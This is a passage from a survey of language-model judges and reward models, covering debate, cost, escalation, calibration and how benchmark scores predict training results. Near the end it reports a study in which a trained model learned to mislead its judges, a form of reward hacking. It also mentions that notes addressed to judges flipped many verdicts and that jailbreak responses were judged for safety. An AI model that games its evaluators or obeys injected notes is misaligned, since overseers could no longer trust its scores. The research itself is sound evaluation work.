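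These two examples were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen. In the first, Alice was already wrong before the discussion began, so a single judge might have made the same mistake. But the debate removed the chance for Bob and Carol to outvote her. If they had judged separately, they might not have invented the same false claim.

This conformity has the same effect as copying in the panel example. If the later speakers always follow the first, three judges that are each right 70% of the time are also right 70% of the time as a group, instead of 78.4%. The group does worse than a single member only if wrong arguments persuade the judges more often than right ones, or if the discussion introduces new errors.

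Wrong arguments may have an advantage when a claim is easier to make than to check. In the earlier question about numbers divisible by 3 or 5, one agent might insist that there are seven multiples of 15 up to 100, so the total must be 46. Another agent can accept this immediately, but has to list the multiples and find only six in order to reject it. Claims about what a long program does are even harder to check.

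### A safety judge that uses debate

Some evidence favours debate. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a judge that decides whether a model responded harmfully to an attempt to get around its safeguards. They tested it on 11,100 human-labelled responses covering 100 harmful goals, 12 attack methods and 11 target models or configurations.

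One multi-agent judge first screens out clear refusals, removes meaningless text from the response and selects five aspects of safety that matter for the case. A critic then argues that the response is unsafe, and a defender challenges the critic's claims. They reply to each other for a limited number of rounds but stop early if they converge or start to repeat themselves. A third agent reads the exchange and gives a risk score out of ten.

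Lin and colleagues measure agreement with the human labels by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of cases and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.6. The table compares their judge with JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent judge, on the same models. The costs are in US dollars per 1,000 judgments, at prices from July and August 2025.

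| Model | JailJudge: κ | Cost | Lin and colleagues' judge: κ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.433 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.512 | 0.27 | 0.644 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.563 | 0.46 | 0.653 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | 0.43 | 0.733 | 0.41 |

The new judge agreed more closely with people than the other system did on all four models, at the same or lower cost, so a larger budget can't explain its advantage. But both systems use several agents, so the comparison doesn't show that debate is better than a single judge. A single GPT-4o did slightly better than either system, with a κ of 0.759, but cost $0.90 per 1,000 judgments, a little over twice as much as the new judge on Qwen3-14B.

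Lin and colleagues also report that their judge beat single small models with matched prompts, and that a few rounds of debate produced most of the gain. This is better evidence that the discussion helps, but a debate uses several calls and a single prompt uses one. An equal-cost control would average repeated scores from one Qwen3-14B. Averaging alone raised accuracy in Lail and Markham's tests, so a gain over a single call doesn't by itself show that the agents benefit from reading each other's arguments.

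Debate may also suit this task better because whether a response is harmful often depends on context that a critic or defender can point out, while a disputed calculation has to be checked. The critic and defender also have opposing roles, so they aren't supposed to agree with the first speaker the way Bob and Carol agreed with Alice.

The comparison with GPT-4o may be slightly unfair to the debate, because GPT-4o's scores helped determine which human labels were rechecked. Human reviewers rechecked a label when the first human score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than two points apart. They didn't see the models' scores, but labels could change where GPT-4o strongly disagreed with the first person and not where all three agreed, which could have raised GPT-4o's measured agreement with the final labels.

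## Cost per judgment and ways to combine designs

Lin and colleagues' debate judge made several calls per verdict but cost less than half as much as a single GPT-4o judge, because it used a much smaller model. Comparing costs therefore requires both the number of calls and the price of each. The table gives the number of calls needed to judge one pair and to choose the best of 16 answers, with pairwise judges running every pair in both orders.

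| Design | One pair | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted or fine-tuned judge, pairwise | 2 calls | 240 calls |
| Panel of three, pairwise | 6 calls | 720 calls |
| ChatEval with two members | up to 12 calls | up to 1,440 calls |
| Prompted judge, pointwise | 2 calls | 16 calls |
| Reward model | 2 short passes | 16 short passes |

ChatEval needs up to four turns of discussion and two scorings for each order of the answers. Its later calls are also longer because they include the earlier messages. If the question, answers and instructions take up 1,500 tokens and each message adds 200, the six calls for one order process 11,800 input tokens, compared with 1,500 for a single verdict. A reward model, which generates no text, needs the least computation.

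A pairwise judge can choose among 16 answers with a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, or 30 calls if it judges each pair in both orders. However, one wrong verdict can eliminate the correct answer. If only one answer is correct and the judge picks it 90% of the time in each comparison, that answer wins all four rounds only 66% of the time.

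### What a verdict costs

Subramanian recorded how many tokens each judge used and multiplied the counts by list prices. The table gives the results for JudgeBench with each pair judged in only one order, so some accuracies differ slightly from those averaged over both orders.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 63.3% | $0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69.9% | $0.29 |
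| GPT-5.6, reasoning off | 84.4% | $3.29 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning on | 93.4% | $6.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning on | 94.7% | $13.33 |

Reasoning roughly doubled the cost of GPT-5.6, adding $3.47. At the model's output price, that pays for about 290 tokens per pair, far fewer than the median of 3,319 that the small Qwen3.5-4B used for reasoning.

Haiku cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, GPT-5.6 cost $2 and $12, and Opus cost $4 and $20. The GPT-5.6 price is an assumption, because the service that Subramanian used didn't identify which version it supplied. Kev-4B ran on a laptop, and its cost is what the same input would have cost at JEV's price, with no charge for output.

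### When training a judge pays for itself

These are running costs. A trained judge also has a training cost, which its developer pays once. If training costs T and lowers the cost of a verdict from c_old to c_new, the judge pays for itself after

T / (c_old − c_new) verdicts.

Suppose a developer spends $2,000 (an invented figure) on data and computing to build a judge as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning but as cheap to run as Kev-4B. The new judge saves $3.20 per 1,000 verdicts compared with GPT-5.6, so the developer recovers the $2,000 after 625,000 verdicts. Comparing every pair among 16 answers in both orders takes 240 verdicts per question, so the developer would break even after about 2,600 questions, a number easily reached while training a model. A team that needs 10,000 verdicts a month would take more than five years to break even.

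The break-even point depends heavily on which judge the new one replaces. If Haiku is accurate enough for the task, replacing it saves only $0.20 per 1,000 verdicts, and the break-even point rises to 10 million verdicts. A fall in the price of GPT-5.6 would also raise the break-even point. Someone who downloads a judge another developer trained pays only the running cost.

### One reference answer for 16 candidates

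Subramanian measured the cost of best-of-16 selection on 300 questions from PPE, 180 of which have a single right answer. For each of those 180, a decision model checked all 16 candidates against one reference answer from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The text-writing judges had no reference answer and gave each candidate a score from 1 to 100. A random choice would be correct about 41% of the time.

| Judge | Correct answer chosen | Cost per question |
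|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 with shared reference | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
| Kev-4B with shared reference | 87.2% | $0.0049 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.7% | $0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning on | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning on | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

JEV scored within half a point of GPT-5.6 at about a sixteenth of the cost. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so JEV could still be somewhat worse than GPT-5.6. Opus is probably better than both. GPT-5.6's price is uncertain, but that hardly affects the cost comparison, because GPT-5.6 also wrote the references and its price is therefore part of JEV's cost. If the true price were half the assumed one, JEV would still cost only about a fourteenth as much as GPT-5.6.

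Most of the saving comes from solving each question once. Scoring just one of the 16 candidates with GPT-5.6 cost $0.0052, as much as JEV's whole procedure. Other cheap judges could also use a reference solution. Adding one to Haiku's 16 calls would bring the cost to roughly $0.007 per question, but Subramanian didn't test this.

A reference saves much less when there are only two answers to judge. Judging JudgeBench using Kev-4B with a new reference for every pair cost $4.47 per 1,000 pairs, about two thirds as much as having GPT-5.6 judge them with reasoning. A user who only wants the right answer could take GPT-5.6's solution and ignore the candidates. The shared reference is more useful to a developer who is training another model and needs a reward for every candidate.

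The other 120 questions, on programming and following precise instructions, have no single answer to use as a reference. DReX-Max with a checklist was the best decision model on these questions, choosing a correct answer for 83%, compared with 85% for Opus. Over all 300 questions it trailed Opus by 11 points (79.3% against 90.7%), so nearly all of that gap comes from the questions with a single right answer.

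The text-writing judges' accuracy depended heavily on the rating scale. When they scored the 16 candidates from 1 to 6 in an earlier run, an average of between 10 and 15 tied for first place. With ties broken at random, Opus chose a correct answer for only 67.3% of the 300 questions. The 1–100 scale raised this to 90.7%.

### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A user can also save money by having a cheap judge decide the pairs it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger judge. This is called escalation. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

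1. The cheap judge compares the two answers and gives A a probability p of being better.
2. Its confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.
3. If the confidence is at least a threshold τ, the cheap judge's choice is final.
4. Otherwise, the stronger judge compares the answers and its choice is final.

With τ = 0.9, the cheap judge decides a pair when p is 0.95 or 0.04, and passes it to the stronger judge when p is 0.69. The average cost per pair is c + eS, where c is the cheap judge's cost per pair, S is the stronger judge's cost per pair, and e is the share of pairs passed on.

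The stronger judge never receives a pair on which the cheap judge is confident and wrong, so the cheap judge's confidence has to be a good guide to its accuracy. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that verdicts with a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration groups verdicts by stated probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. In Subramanian's tests, JEV had the smallest average gap of any judge, at 1.9 percentage points, while Opus's was 8.7.

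Calibration lets a user choose a threshold from the probabilities alone, but escalation also needs confidence to be higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. A judge that gave every verdict a probability of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence wouldn't show which pairs to escalate. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. Across five tests, AUROC was 0.71 to 0.90 for JEV and pplx-decider, and 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B.

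In an early version of escalation, Huang and colleagues (2024) had two fine-tuned judges, JudgeLM-7B and Auto-J, pass the half of the cases they were least sure about to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5% for JudgeLM and from 69.1% to 77.2% for Auto-J, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Passing on a fixed share makes the cost predictable, but it sends half the cases to GPT-4 even when the cheap judge could handle nearly all of them.

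Subramanian used thresholds instead. Each threshold was the lowest that brought accuracy within one point of the stronger judge's on 30% of the questions. The table gives results on the other 70%, with Opus as the stronger judge. The second-to-last column shows the accuracy expected from passing on the same number of pairs at random.

| Test | Cheap judge | Alone | Passed on | With escalation | At random | Opus alone |
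|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 86.7% | 94.4% |
| JudgeBench | JEV 1.14 | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| JudgeBench | Kev-4B | 65.3% | 67% | 89.5% | 84.9% | 94.4% |
| LLMBar | pplx-decider 1.2 | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| LLMBar | JEV 1.14 | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% |

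On LLMBar, pplx-decider with escalation matched Opus at 21% of the cost. However, pplx-decider alone was only about five pairs behind Opus, so escalation had little room to improve it. On JudgeBench, a harder test of the method, escalation gained 10 points, but escalating pairs at random would have gained about half of that.

Another alternative to escalation is to use a mid-priced judge for every pair. On JudgeBench, pplx-decider with escalation cost about $5.70 per 1,000 pairs, 43% as much as Opus. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 and scored about two points higher, though its score is for the full set of pairs. With JEV as the cheap judge, escalation cost about $8.30, more than GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and was no more accurate. JEV with a new reference for each pair scored 91.4% and would cost about $4.50, so references look like the better value for questions with one checkable answer.

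Escalation compares better on LLMBar, where Subramanian had no reference answers to use. Escalation with pplx-decider cost about $0.90 per 1,000 pairs, half as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and was at least as accurate.

A threshold can also fail on new questions. On RewardBench 2, the questions used to set JEV's threshold happened to be easier than the rest. As a result, JEV passed no questions on to Opus and scored 82.0%, while Opus would have scored 90.5%. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled examples from the same task. Li and colleagues had more success with an earlier version of JEV. According to Subramanian, their fixed threshold let that version decide 53.7% of the items itself, with a loss of 0.6 points.

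### Fast verdicts and written reasoning in one model

Instead of calling a second model, a judge can give a quick verdict and write out its reasoning only when it is unsure. *CAMEL* does this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model first generates a single verdict token, and its confidence is

|log P(A) − log P(B)|.

If the natural-log probabilities of the two labels differ by less than 5, the model reconsiders in writing and gives a second verdict. The threshold is strict, because at a difference of 5 one label is 148 times as probable as the other, or about 99.3% against 0.7%.

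A model that has already given a verdict may just stick with it. To discourage this, *CAMEL* includes every training pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, and rewards only the final verdict. The evidence that this helps is weak. When both models always reconsidered their first verdict, the one trained this way averaged 82.9% over three tests, and the one trained without forced verdicts averaged 82.7%.

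Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained smaller Qwen3 models to work similarly. They first trained each model to give its verdict in the first token, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss, and then trained its written reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model reasons only if two measures are both low. The first is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The second falls when other tokens get noticeable probability, as they might if neither label fit. To start the reasoning, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, so the model can reuse its earlier processing of the question and answers.

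The table compares both systems with versions that never or always reason.

| System | Test | Never reasons | Reasons when unsure | Always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CAMEL*, 14B | RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| *CAMEL*, 14B | RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| *CAMEL*, 14B | JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | RewardBench | 87.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | RM-Bench | 80.3% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
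| Wu and colleagues, 8B | JudgeBench | 65.1% | 73.0% | 72.4% |

Selective reasoning kept more than four fifths of the benefit for *CAMEL* on RewardBench, but only about three fifths on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on any test. (These JudgeBench figures, like Skywork's, appear to weight the four categories equally.)

A reward model can also consult a separate judge when it is uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' system, an 8B reward model passes uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Wu and colleagues compare this system with their own judge. At its best setting, the system scored 91.6% on RewardBench, about the same as Wu and colleagues' judge, and 81.9% on RM-Bench, six points lower. The comparison includes neither the system's cost nor its JudgeBench score, so it doesn't show whether consulting an outside judge is worth the money on correctness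 pairs.

### Where escalation saves little

Escalation saves the least on hard pairs, because the first judge is seldom confident about them. Wu and colleagues' 8B judge used 39.1% fewer tokens on RewardBench than if it had always reasoned, but only 6.2% fewer on the harder JudgeBench. A weak first judge also limits the savings on easier pairs. Kev-4B had to escalate 80% of the LLMBar pairs to come within a point of Opus.

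The first judge must also be much cheaper than the second. If the first costs c per judgment, the second costs S, and a share e of judgments is escalated, escalation costs less than always using the stronger judge only if e is below 1 − c/S. A decision model costs a few per cent as much as Opus, so this condition is easy to meet. In one set-up that Lail and Markham tried on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.4 mini scored every answer eight times, then GPT-5.4 rescored the uncertain ones. The first stage alone cost about a quarter as much as scoring every answer eight times with GPT-5.4.

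The variation in mini's scores for an answer was also a weak signal of uncertainty, predicting mini's errors with an AUROC of only about 0.60. A version that used this variation to decide how many GPT-5.4 scores to request reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging eight mini scores alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. The 74.9% figure comes from only about 340 questions and has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, but the simpler method was also cheaper.

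Part of the problem may be that Lail and Markham measured uncertainty separately for each answer. If one answer averages 9 and another varies between 2 and 5, rescoring the second is unlikely to change the winner. The gap between the two highest averages might work better, because it reflects how uncertain the choice of winner is.

Escalation also doesn't help when the cheap judge is already about as accurate as the expensive one. On MT-Bench, Kev-4B matched the human preference on 83.0% of pairs and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 83.5%. The threshold escalated none of these pairs, and judging them cost about a tenth as much as with GPT-5.6.

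## Whether the ranking holds on other tests and in use

Kev-4B nearly ties GPT-5.6 on MT-Bench, which tests preference, but trails it by 18 points on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. The other decision models in Subramanian's study show a similar pattern. When the 14 models simply choose between two answers, their accuracy spans 18 points on JudgeBench but only 6 on MT-Bench (80.2% to 86.3%), where ten of them score slightly above GPT-5.6 (83.1%). Most of the differences on MT-Bench could be chance, because the scores come from 313 pairs and have a margin of error of about 4 points.

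### Agreement between tests

The decision models finish in a similar order on different tests. Subramanian's figures give a rank correlation of 0.82 between JudgeBench and LLMBar and 0.74 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench. General leaderboards for decision models also predict the order fairly well, although they include no judging tasks. The models' average accuracy on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2 correlates at 0.96 with one leaderboard and 0.95 with another. Without the Kev models, whose leaderboard entries are for later versions, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.78. The results are apparently similar across tests largely because they all depend on the underlying model's general ability.

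Feng and colleagues calculated SAGE's correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with LLMBar and RewardBench 2 only for prompted models, so these correlations also don't show whether a reward model or a debate that does well on one test will do well on another. SAGE takes some of its questions from RewardBench 2, which may raise the correlation between the two tests.

*SLMJury* shows the clearest change in ranking. Its 16 small judges, which had marked answers as correct or incorrect when given the solution, also rated 1,600 summaries and 80 conversations from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference ratings for the five judges that were best at marking answers.

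| Judge | Rank on correctness | Summaries, against people | Conversations, against large models | Rank on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.215 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.487 | 0.550 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.453 | 0.466 | 4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 4 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 5 | 0.479 | 0.570 | 1 |

*SLMJury* concludes that checking correctness and rating quality draw on different abilities. Phi-4's fall to ninth place on rating conversations is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the reference ratings came from two large language models, one of them the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. The reasoning versions of Phi-4 may just rate more like those models. Against human ratings of summaries, Phi-4 stayed first. Across all 16 judges, accuracy at checking correctness correlated at 0.84 with agreement with people on summaries, and at 0.61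 with agreement with the large models on conversations.

### Reward models and prompted judges on code

In the 2024 JudgeBench comparison, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50% on coding. They did better on the coding part of PPE, a similarly built test from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPE's answers come from four models instead of one, and the judges compared each pair in a single random order, so guessing scores 50% for every design. The coding questions are short programming problems from a collection called MBPP-Plus.

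| Judge | Design | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-RM, 8B | reward model | 68% | 74% |
| Athene-RM, 70B | reward model | 79% | 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 63% | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 70% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | prompted | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini, Arena-Hard prompt | prompted | 81% | 54% |

The prompted judges score highest on maths and the best reward models score highest on code, but answer length may explain the coding result. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer, and it scored 31% on coding. If so, the correct program is the shorter one in about 69% of the pairs, and always picking the shorter program would beat every judge in the comparison except OffsetBias-RM. OffsetBias-RM was trained on data meant to counter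 biases such as a preference for longer answers. That training would raise its coding score even if it couldn't assess what a program does, so the coding result is poor evidence that reward models are good at judging code.

### Choosing and revising answers

A test of pairs only approximates best-of-N selection. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested selection directly with a benchmark called JETTS. Eight models of 6.7 to 72 billion parameters answered questions on maths, programming and instruction following. For each question, a model gave one greedy answer, always choosing the most probable token, and nine randomly sampled ones. Ten fine-tuned judges, three reward models and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B then chose from the same ten answers.

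Zhou and colleagues measure how much a judge helps by

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy),

where p_judge is the average score of the chosen answers, p_greedy that of the greedy answers, and p_oracle the score of a perfect judge. If the greedy answer is right 60% of the time, at least one of the ten is right 80% of the time, and the judge's choice is right 63.5% of the time, h is 0.175. A negative h means that the user would do better to skip the judge and take the greedy answer.

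The next table gives h for selection and for beam search, in which the judge chooses among partial answers as the model writes them. The model proposes ten versions of the next line, the judge keeps five, and the model continues each in two ways.

| Judge | Selection | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork critic, 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
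| Best reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis, 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Two of the 70B fine-tuned judges beat the best reward model at selection, but the largest reward model tested had 27 billion parameters, so size could account for their lead. The fine-tuned judges with 12 billion parameters or fewer all did worse than the best reward model. Judges also needed at least 45 comparisons per question, while a reward model needed ten scores. When the judges instead scored answers one at a time, they were so lenient that many answers tied for the top score, and selection was usually worse than with pairwise comparison.

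The two Skywork critics differ by about 4 points on both RewardBench and JudgeBench, but on JETTS the larger one helps more than four times as much. A developer who relied on RewardBench or JudgeBench might choose the smaller 8B critic to save money and lose most of the benefit.

In JETTS, how much a judge helped depended as much on the domain as on the judge. Nearly every judge, including the reward models and the prompted Llama, helped most with instruction following, helped less with maths, and usually made results worse on code. Larger judges did better in maths but not in code. The fine-tuned 7B and 8B judges beat the prompted Llama clearly on instruction following and moderately on maths, but did worse than it on code. This agrees with JudgeBench, where training did not improve the Skywork critics on coding, so the weakness seems to carry over from comparing pairs to selecting among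 responses. Newer judges may not share it, since none of the judges in JETTS had a reasoning mode and GPT-5.6 gets nearly all of JudgeBench's coding pairs right.

For maths, users can instead do without a judge and take the most common final answer among the ten. No judge reliably beat this method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, only SFR-Judge 70B and the Skywork 70B critic improved on it substantially, and only when fairly weak models wrote the answers.

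In beam search, every fine-tuned judge did worse than a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters, which reached 0.195. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. This one was trained to assess unfinished solutions, while the judges were trained on complete answers.

In the revision task, a fine-tuned judge criticised an answer, the model rewrote it up to nine times, and the judge picked the best version. The last column compares the result with either the greedy answer or ordinary selection from ten answers, whichever is less favourable to the judge. A value below 1 means that revision did worse than that baseline, and revision didn't beat the baseline for any of the judges. Themis comes closest to 1, but this doesn't show that it judges well, because a judge that is bad at selection would score exactly 1 if it never asked for a change and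 so left the greedy answer as it was. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticised correct ones for small matters of style.

### From test scores to training results

*RewardBench 2* reports how well its scores predict selection and training. In the selection experiment, 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers to each question in seven existing tests. Their scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The group included strong and weak models, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the result is still good evidence that accuracy on a test carries over to selection.

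In the training experiment, 17 reward models guided the reinforcement learning of the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low scores on RewardBench 2 predicted poor results. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 mostly produced about equally good models, near the 60.3 that the starting model reaches with a simpler training method. It mattered more whether the reward model was built on the same base model as the model being trained. Reward models built on a different one often brought little improvement, even when they had top scores. To benefit from the training recipe of such a reward model, developers would have to repeat it on the matching base model.

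Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each pick preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models without knowing which is which, cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies. The 2024 JudgeBench comparison had also included four of the nine reward models.

| Reward model | JudgeBench | Arena score of the trained model |
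|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 64.29% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63.43% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.29% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 59.43% | 1204 |

Of the four reward models, the one that scored lowest on JudgeBench produced the best model. Training with the other three left Llama near its starting Arena score of 1178. The JudgeBench differences are within the margin of error, and a lead of 31 Arena points means winning only about 54% of votes, so the reversal is modest. But it does show that a difference of a few points on correctness pairs is a poor guide to which reward model will produce answers that people like.

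Among nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores. Accuracy at predicting human votes was a better guide, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and the Arena scores. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many measures, so the correlation for the best ones is probably too high.

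Lai and colleagues compared a prompted judge, Qwen3-14B, with a fine-tuned one, RRM-32B. The judges scored within a point of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had reached 37–62% of its correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. This fits the idea that a model learns to produce whatever its judge wrongly rewards, although comparing two judges of different sizes can't establish the cause.

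### Training with judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge under controlled conditions. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and had it score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used those judges to train other models. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the resulting models.

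The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Those without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Those with reasoning, up to 8 billion parameters, first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is the standard's score and ŝ is the judge's. Giving a 7 to an answer that deserves a 9 earns 0.95, and giving it a 0 earns nothing. Output without a valid score earns −1.

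Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for up to 1,200 steps. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the standard on a fixed set of 738 examples (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and what happened to the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the models trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Standard's score during training |
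|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the standard | 89.7 | rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | fails to reach high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | fails to reach high scores |

In every run, the training judge ended up giving the models nearly full marks. With the judges that don't reason, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell while the training judge's kept rising. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Agreement with the standard on fixed examples didn't predict which judges would fail. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but still failed, while a 4B judge with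 reasoning appeared to succeed.

Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs of the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had succeeded by learning to mislead judges about what the request called for and how good the response was. It no longer answered requests properly. GPT-OSS-120B gave its outputs high scores even after the researchers added warnings to the judge's instructions. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The models trained from the two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama model.

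The scores more likely rose because the judges with reasoning had learned GPT-OSS-120B's way of reasoning, including its blind spots, than because the models trained with them wrote better answers. Answers that fooled the small judge would then fool GPT-OSS-120B too. Results from the judges that skipped the imitation stage support this explanation. At 4B, their agreement was less than a point lower, but the models trained with them exploited weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120B didn't share. Neither people nor a program checked the quality of the answers, so the study can't establish which kind of judge produced the more useful model at any stage.

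Judging in pairs didn't help. The 8B judge with reasoning matched the standard's choice on 94.8% of pairs and the one without reasoning on 90.0%, but training still went wrong in the same two ways. Judging in pairs also took about six times as long.

Most of the requests in this study had no single right answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that when there is one, a judge is much harder to mislead if it first commits to its own solution. The general design of a judge offers less protection. In Subramanian's tests, a note addressed to the judge reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for each of five decision models, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for each of the other nine, so resistance depended on the individual model.
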